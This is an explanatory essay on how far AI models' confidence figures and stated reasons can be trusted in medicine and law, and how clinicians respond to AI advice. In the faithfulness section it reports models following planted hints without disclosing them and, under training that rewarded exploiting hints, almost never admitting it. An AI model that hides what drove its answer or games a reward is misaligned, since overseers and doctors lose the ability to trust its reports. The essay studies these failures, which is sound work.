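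Neither well-calibrated trust nor a low ECE shows a doctor which answers to check. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

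The *Brier score* responds to both problems. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The 100 answers at 90% confidence, 70 of them correct, score 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as if the model had stated 50% confidence in every answer.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it, which works with any product. But the reply is more generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.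 For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

Software can instead read the probability the model assigned to its answer. This is straightforward in a multiple-choice test, where the answer is one letter. It is much harder for a discharge summary, because a model can word the same correct summary in thousands of ways and each wording gets only a tiny share of the probability. Many vendors also don't let customers see these probabilities.

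The probabilities a model assigns to its answers also need correcting. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,816 English medical exam questions. The model assigned its answer a probability above 99% on 69% of the questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Mariya then used *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by one number chosen using questions with known answers. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 39 percentage points to 7.

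Scaling makes confidence scores less extreme, but it barely helps if those scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A second model, Jais, had an ECE of only 4 points after scaling, because its confidence was about 70%, close to its average accuracy, on almost every question. Its AUROC was 0.60 in English and 0.58 in Arabic, so its confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were correct.

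The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten runs recommend the same drug, the confidence is 80%. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it takes ten runs, and a model that has firmly learned something false will give the same wrong answer every time.

None of these is always the best. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poor, or the reverse, so a hospital has to test whichever figure it shows to doctors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in vendors' public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They blame poor calibration partly on instruction tuning and training on human ratings, which tend to make it worse even as accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero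 as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

### How well models state their confidence

A 2025 Carnegie Mellon study made chatbots' overconfidence widely known. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that the researchers asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as trivia and recognising sketches, and to estimate their scores afterwards. Both were overconfident beforehand, but only the people tended to lower their estimates after the task. Google's Gemini expected to recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised 14. The researchers collected the data over two years, so these chatbots are now old.

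Later models do better, though unevenly. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Their average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In estimating how long a person will live, where life tables supply the true probabilities, models trained to reason before answering had an average ECE of about 4 points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models.

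ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable except by luck. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), but five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest in the study. A single volunteer with a minute per question is not much of a human standard. Still, the best models clearly can state useful confidence on short questions with definite answers.

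This ability may not carry over to questions of judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no useful indication of whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the stated figure depended mostly on which model gave it.

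#### Acting on uncertainty

A model might have usable information about its own uncertainty but report it badly. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tests this with a method borrowed from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the paper's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, after being shown how the teammate performed on 50 earlier questions. A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong should pass those questions to the teammate.

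The models used their internal uncertainty to some extent when deciding whether to delegate. After Ackerman controlled for how hard the questions looked, the correlation between a model's internal uncertainty and its decision to delegate reached about 0.3 to 0.5 at best, and newer models tended to do better. The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked, sometimes instead of any internal signal. This might be worrying in a hospital, because a dangerous case can look routine.

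#### Training for self-knowledge

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to train models to know what they can and can't do. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. Its reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority:

reward = (judgements agreeing with the majority) / 8

If a task is judged feasible six times out of eight, the reward is 0.75. Over 30 rounds, the consistency score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, which the paper reports as a 28% gain relative to the starting score.

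The formula's weakness is that it has no term for whether the judgement is correct, so a model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward. In practice, the models began to produce tasks that were too simple or too complicated, which Kale and Dhami had to filter out. Llama's score for recognising unanswerable questions in a separate test set rose from 56 to 63 out of 100, which is some evidence of a real benefit. But both models in the study were small, and the result is far from a clinical tool that can detect its own limits.

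The paper's motivating claim, that even the best models misjudge their competence in more than one case in five, has the same problem. It comes from *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025), in which models wrote feasible and infeasible tasks and then attempted them. The best models treated a task the same way both times in 80% of cases. They were inconsistent in the other 20%, but a model could also be consistently wrong about what it can do.

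### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A confidence figure is most useful when something happens because of it. The hospital could set a threshold and send every answer below it to a pharmacist. Where to set it depends on how much worse an error is than a review. Suppose one wrong answer costs as much as k reviews, and the pharmacist always catches the error. Accepting an answer with probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × k on average, and reviewing it costs 1. The hospital should therefore review whenever

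p < 1 − 1/k

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review is 90%. This threshold works only if the stated confidence is calibrated. If answers given at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, accepting one is on average three times as bad as reviewing it (0.3 × 10 = 3), although the rule treats the two as equally good.

Having a person handle the questions a model is less confident about can leave that person with most of the work. If Mariya's Qwen model answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, its error rate would fall from 43.9% to 9.8%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 200, get about 20 of those wrong, and leave 800 to a person. A stronger model would leave fewer, but the same trade-off would apply.

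In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models to choose which of several holdings (a court's rulings on points of law) a legal citation referred to. Demir had removed the correct holding from 31% of the items, so the right response to those was "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of all items. Demir then accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, which lowered wrong citations to 9.4% but raised needless reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 items, that is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more needless reviews. The lawyer would also have to review items where the correct holding was missing, but she would want to see those.

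When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models referred more than half the items to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less. Nobody seems to have estimated the true ratio for legal work, and it surely differs between a first draft and an appeal. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm should choose the threshold, not the vendor. These calculations also assume that professionals review the referred cases properly.

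### Testing whether a reason is faithful

A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the answer. It can still be wrong, as when it cites an outdated guideline that the model did rely on. A medically correct explanation is unfaithful if the answer came from factors other than those it names.

Researchers can't read the true reason off the network, so they plant one, in what is known as the hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and it answers A. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the professor. The disclosure rate counts only the switches:

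disclosure rate = (switches where the explanation acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If 300 answers switch and 75 explanations acknowledge the hint, the rate is 25%.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer. These features changed models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), its best-known results were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its working in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of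 the time.

Young repeated the hint test on twelve open models and found much higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, his criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and the version of R1 may have changed, so his results don't show that the Anthropic figures were wrong. The scoring method alone can change the result a great deal. One Qwen model scored 68.3% with an AI judge and 98.9% with a procedure that first searched for keywords. It seems safer to conclude that influenced models often fail to mention the hint than to attach a fixed percentage to any of them.

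His most relevant finding for users is that models mention the hint far more often in their working than in their final answers. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its working and never in its final answers. Many products hide the working or show only a summary, so the doctor would usually see the less informative text.

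#### Hints in medical questions

Misleading hints occur naturally in hospitals. A wrong diagnosis can pass from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) imitated this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* by adding one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim or an unsupported assertion that a certain option was correct.

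GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the bare assertion. It gave the assertion much more weight when it seemed to come from an authority than from a patient. In a subset of 1,153 questions, its visible responses didn't mention the fabricated claim 52% of the time and the assertion 87% of the time. These rates aren't comparable with Young's because they cover all responses, including those in which the model resisted the hint. Where the response didn't mention the assertion, the model had still adopted the wrong answer in 61% of cases. A doctor reading such a response would have no reason to check the bad note.

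An earlier study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), found much the same on 100 exam questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a wrong hint 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these trials and the other two almost never did, yet Claude still followed 80% of the wrong hints.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to cite the parts of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then blanked out those parts one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against the stated reasoning than the hints. If three symptoms all point to the same disease, removing one may leave the diagnosis unchanged even though the model used all three.

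#### Evidence in favour of stated reasons

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests depend on a weakness that will disappear as models improve. (GPT-5.4's results suggest that it hasn't disappeared yet.) They propose a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. An observer model sees that the tested model has diagnosed heart disease in one patient and must predict its answer for another patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

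gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour rises from 70% to 80% after reading its stated reasons, the observer has gained 10 of the 30 points available, or a third. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average gain by this measure ranged from 11% to 37%, so stated reasons contain information about what the model will do.

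Most of this gain doesn't require self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). That drop is some evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

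### What an unfaithful reason is still good for

Suppose the ward assistant recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner and gives the patient's failing kidneys as the reason. The doctor can look up the kidney test and the dosing guideline. If both support the lower dose, she has good grounds to prescribe it, even if the assistant copied the dose from an old letter and added the reason afterwards. She is relying on the reason as an argument, and its soundness doesn't depend on who made it or why.

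But she has learned nothing about how the assistant will treat the next patient, whose old letter may contain a mistake. To find out whether kidney function affects the assistant's doses, someone has to test it on altered records. Asking the assistant again doesn't help much. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that one clinical model's explanations were highly consistent from run to run but low in faithfulness.

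Even as an argument, a reason is useful only if somebody checks it against its source. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, the filing cited a real authority for a claim that the authority doesn't support. A lawyer who checked only that the authority existed would have missed the error.

### Unfamiliar cases

A model's stated confidence is least reliable on the hardest questions, where the doctor needs it most. On the hardest version of the life expectancy test in Michael and colleagues' study, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of their answers were right. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but not nearly enough.

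John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. Ten of these concerned an area of law that parliament changed in 2018, after decades of judgments under the old rule. The chatbots got 80% to 100% right on basic topics such as offer and acceptance, but only 50% to 70% on the ten problems about the changed law. Meta AI, the weakest on those ten, gave an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10 over the whole test. On 31.7% of all the problems, it was wrong but at least 9 out of 10 confident. Ten problems is a small sample, and the prompt told each chatbot to rule like a Supreme Court judge, which may have discouraged it from expressing doubt.

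Corrections from outside the model share this limit. Temperature scaling uses past cases to adjust the numbers. *Conformal prediction* uses them to replace the single answer with a list that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Mariya's lists met that target, but Qwen's lists for English questions contained an average of 2.5 of the four options. The rate is guaranteed only if new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, so a hospital that calibrated its assistant on adults would have no guarantee for newborns. The guarantee also doesn't cover questions whose right answer isn't among the options. In Demir's test, the text-writing models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of such cases.

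Stated reasons fail on unfamiliar cases mainly because they leave things out. For example, a patient's penicillin allergy may appear only in a note of her daughter's phone call. The assistant recommends a penicillin and explains that it suits the infection, her weight and her kidney function. Those reasons may all be true and may even be what produced the answer, so the explanation could pass a test of faithfulness. But the doctor can't learn from it about a note that the assistant overlooked. The confidence figure doesn't help either if the assistant treats this as an ordinary infection because it missed the note.

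*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The reasoning may therefore reveal more of the process on a difficult problem than on an easy one. This would help the doctor only if she could see the reasoning and spot an error in it, even though the kind of case may be new to her too.

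## How professionals respond to the information they are given

Showing a doctor an AI system's confidence, a reason for its advice or a warning helps a patient only if it leads the doctor to rely on the system more appropriately. Ideally, doctors would follow more of the system's correct advice and reject more of its incorrect advice. Few displays have achieved both, and many experiments report only an overall score that combines the two.

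### Wrong advice and a traffic light

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences have run two of the most direct tests. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received these unaltered, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

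Doctors offered error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the group offered flawed advice scored 14.0 points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases, so the difference probably came mostly from the other three, where it would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors may have been larger.

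Training clearly did not make these doctors immune to automation bias. It is harder to say how much of the 14-point gap the bias explains, because no group worked without AI. Correct advice may have helped the error-free group do better than its members would have done alone, in which case part of the gap would come from that help rather than from the errors shown to the other group.

A Spanish study shows why an unaided group matters. For *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions every time, but the doctors saw them in only some of the consultations. When the assistant's favoured diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors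 who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, simply because the cases were hard. The remaining 17 points may be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.)

The Lahore group's second trial tested a way to protect doctors from such errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors. This time everyone had access to the flawed advice, but one group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces the trial's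 registry entry, gives the rules for the colours:

- red if the rating fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy;
- orange if it reached that level but stayed below 100%;
- green only at 100%.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The light was based on the average rating from three models from different families, not on ChatGPT's assessment of itself. The trial is therefore evidence that an outside check can help doctors, but not that showing them the advising model's own stated confidence would help.

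Even as evidence for outside checks, the trial has limitations. The two cues always appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated. The light seems the more likely cause, since a benchmark figure is the same for every case and doesn't show which recommendations to doubt. The benchmark figure probably also overstated the accuracy of the advice, half of which the researchers had made wrong. The 7.6 points are an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so the warned doctors may also have rejected more good advice.

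Planted errors are also fairly easy for this kind of check to catch. A researcher changed the recommendation, so models that had not made the mistake had a fair chance of flagging it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, other models may well make the same ones. The models in *Strangers to Themselves*, for example, mostly found the same exam subjects hard. The light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis, which might be worse than having no light. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would settle this.

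### Explanations and the way they are laid out

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on explanations. Each of 101 radiologists in the United States received 20 real cases with scans, taken from a published series of diagnostic puzzles. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each (a *differential diagnosis*), or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the output.

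| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

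Radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list of five options gave its first choice in most of the cases where that choice was wrong. Doctors draw up such lists themselves to encourage doubt, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so the reader stops looking for others.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They also do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty, 94.0% followed the diagnosis, compared with 90.8% when both were right.

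The step-by-step group may have done better simply because it had better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changes its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format, 15 with the single diagnosis, and 13 with the list if only the first choice counts. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of better advice, with mixed results. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, where accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. As they point out, this also excludes the cases where AI help made the most difference. A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnoses first and vary only the text around them.

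Older work on medical imaging software suggests that explanations may not help much. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### Citations

Citations look like a better kind of transparency, because a doctor can check a source without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the sources it finds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's, judged whether the cited sources supported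 it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at the decisions in which exactly one of the two, doctor or CORA, was right at first:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
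| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors clearly used the citations, and this was sensible on the whole, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the rest. But in the lower left cell, doctors gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. That is a small number of decisions, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Doctors already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

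Excessive caution was a more common error than the false reliance emphasised in the paper's title. In these 219 decisions, the doctors abandoned 17 right answers when CORA was wrong and failed to correct 61 wrong answers when CORA was right. They ended up right 141 times, but would have been right 171 times if they had always followed CORA. These totals don't justify a hospital telling its doctors to always follow the software, since an abandoned right answer may do more harm than an uncorrected wrong one, and exam-style questions favour a system that searches textbooks. But a display that only made these doctors more suspicious of CORA would probably have lowered their scores.

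### Probabilities and marked doubts

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with stated probabilities as guides for people using AI to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Eighty people, who were not professionals, each answered ten questions with ChatGPT-5's help. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT's answer was right on six and wrong on four. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw ChatGPT's explanation, an expert's explanation, or a probability for each option.

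| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Found the right answer when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Overall accuracy follows from the other two columns:

accuracy = 0.6 × agreement when right + 0.4 × recovery when wrong

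ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone. By this formula, 16 of those points came from people following right answers more often and 8 from their catching more of the wrong ones. Transparency should improve both rates, as it did here, but people still missed more than half of the wrong answers.

The result didn't hold for visual puzzles. People who saw a model's explanation recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any format, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%, although the differences between formats were not quite statistically significant. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, people grew more confident after reading an explanation but no more accurate. The most likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can compare each step of an LSAT explanation with the text of the question,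 whereas a verbal account of a pattern of shapes is harder to check than the pattern itself. If so, medicine falls somewhere in between, because a doctor can check a dose against a guideline in seconds but can't check a claim about a faint shadow on a scan that way.

A model can also mark which parts of its answer are uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, along with a language model's answers, half of which were correct. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw a diagram of the argument with the model's stated uncertainty for each step. This group clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for the group that saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less often (24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%). The two groups were about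 equally accurate (64.6% and 65.7%).

Participants seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking an independent source. One explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. This is a problem because the uncertainty figures came from the model itself, and self-reported confidence is often too high. A third group, which saw doubtful words shaded in red, agreed with the model more often than the group with no uncertainty display (73.0% against 67.4%).

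*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied its answer. Each warning reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but the warnings generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately.

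### Trials with real patients

Everyone in these experiments knew that a mistake would not harm any patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 real patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and sent the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations took 3.14 minutes on average with a report and 4.41 minutes without one.

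Tao and colleagues then checked whether the specialists were copying the chatbot. They tested whether software could tell the clinical notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not. The software did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists had not directly adopted AI text.

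This finding is good evidence against wholesale pasting, and it counts against the expectation that doctors will approve AI output without thinking. It is weaker evidence against influence, because a specialist who accepts the suggested diagnosis and writes it up in her usual shorthand leaves a note that looks like all her others. The suggestions presumably had some effect on the specialists' thinking, since 63 of the 72 who found the tool useful for decisions named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't see what the specialists did with bad advice.

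Professionals can also fail to fully follow sound advice from an AI system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya with 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care after a three-year diploma. For about half of them, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Expert doctors later reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers had followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

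Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often in both groups (2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without). Agweyu and colleagues list several possible reasons, including the clinics' already high standards and patchy use of the tool.

Red lights therefore seem to have worked for doctors in Lahore but often failed in Nairobi. The comparison is loose, because the light in Lahore warned doctors about the AI's work, while the one in Nairobi warned officers about their own. People may well find the first kind of warning easier to accept. The Nairobi officers also had a patient in the room, and probably more waiting outside.

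### Why the amount of trust is the wrong measure

Transparency can also mean telling people that AI was involved. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who discloses it. People consistently placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Being exposed by a third party damaged trust even more.

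The experiments measured how much people trusted, but not whether that trust was deserved. The fall in trust after disclosure therefore does not by itself justify a hospital not telling patients that an AI assistant drafted their discharge summaries. A patient who trusts her doctor less because of the disclosure is making a mistake if the doctor checked the draft line by line, but has learned something true and useful if the doctor signed it unread.

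A warning that makes doctors trust an AI system less helps only if the extra suggestions they reject are mainly wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a warning cuts the share of its suggestions that doctors accept from 90% to 70%. If the doctors become equally wary of right and wrong suggestions, they reject 2 more of the 10 wrong suggestions and 18 more of the 90 right ones. A survey would show that the doctors had become more sceptical, which might look like an improvement, but their patients would probably be worse off.

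Professionals can report less trust in wrong advice and still follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to each review 21 fictional cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They made these errors even though they learned after each case whether the recommendation was correct, feedback that nurses on a ward seldom get.

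*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of the task changed how much people relied on AI without changing the trust they reported. It also cites studies in which measures that made people think harder reduced over-reliance, but the people they helped rated them less favourably. A vendor that chooses between displays by customer satisfaction could therefore reject one that reduces over-reliance.

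### What planted errors leave out

Most of the evidence that wrong advice misleads professionals comes from vignette studies, and in many of these the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. Such experiments can show that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice and can compare two displays under equal conditions, but they can't show how often automation bias harms patients. In both Lahore trials, half the recommendations available to the doctors who got flawed advice were wrong, an error rate at which a hospital would withdraw the assistant. If an assistant erred in one case out of fifty, doctors would have far fewer errors to accept but also less reason to keep checking its advice, and these trials can't establish which effect would be stronger.

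A vignette also gives the doctor all the information she will get about the patient. On a ward, she can examine him, order a blood test, ask a colleague, or notice the next morning that the treatment isn't working, and each of these is a chance to catch the error. But she may also be tired, interrupted and looking after many other patients, which would make her more tempted to sign off quickly than a volunteer with six cases and 75 minutes. A vignette study could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

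A single session also can't show whether doctors learn a system's weak spots over months of use, gradually stop checking its output, or lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted it. After adoption, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

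The planted errors were also statements by the AI, such as a wrong diagnosis, which a doctor can disagree with and a traffic-light display can rate. None of these trials tested whether doctors notice omissions, such as a penicillin allergy missing from a draft, or whether any display would help them do so.

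## Training models to report their own behaviour

A doctor can't react to an omission that nothing on the screen mentions, so an assistant that reported its own omissions would help. Ordinary models report on their own behaviour poorly, but developers have mostly not trained them to do it well, so better reports may be possible. Since late 2025, researchers have tried two main ways of training models to report on themselves. OpenAI rewards a model for reporting honestly on the answer it has just given. A group in Anthropic's fellowship programme trains a small add-on that makes a model describe its lasting habits.

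### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a *confession* when a message asks for one after its answer. In the confession, the model lists every stated or implied instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. For a discharge summary, the model might list "flag every conflict between a drug and a recorded allergy" and mark it as not met.

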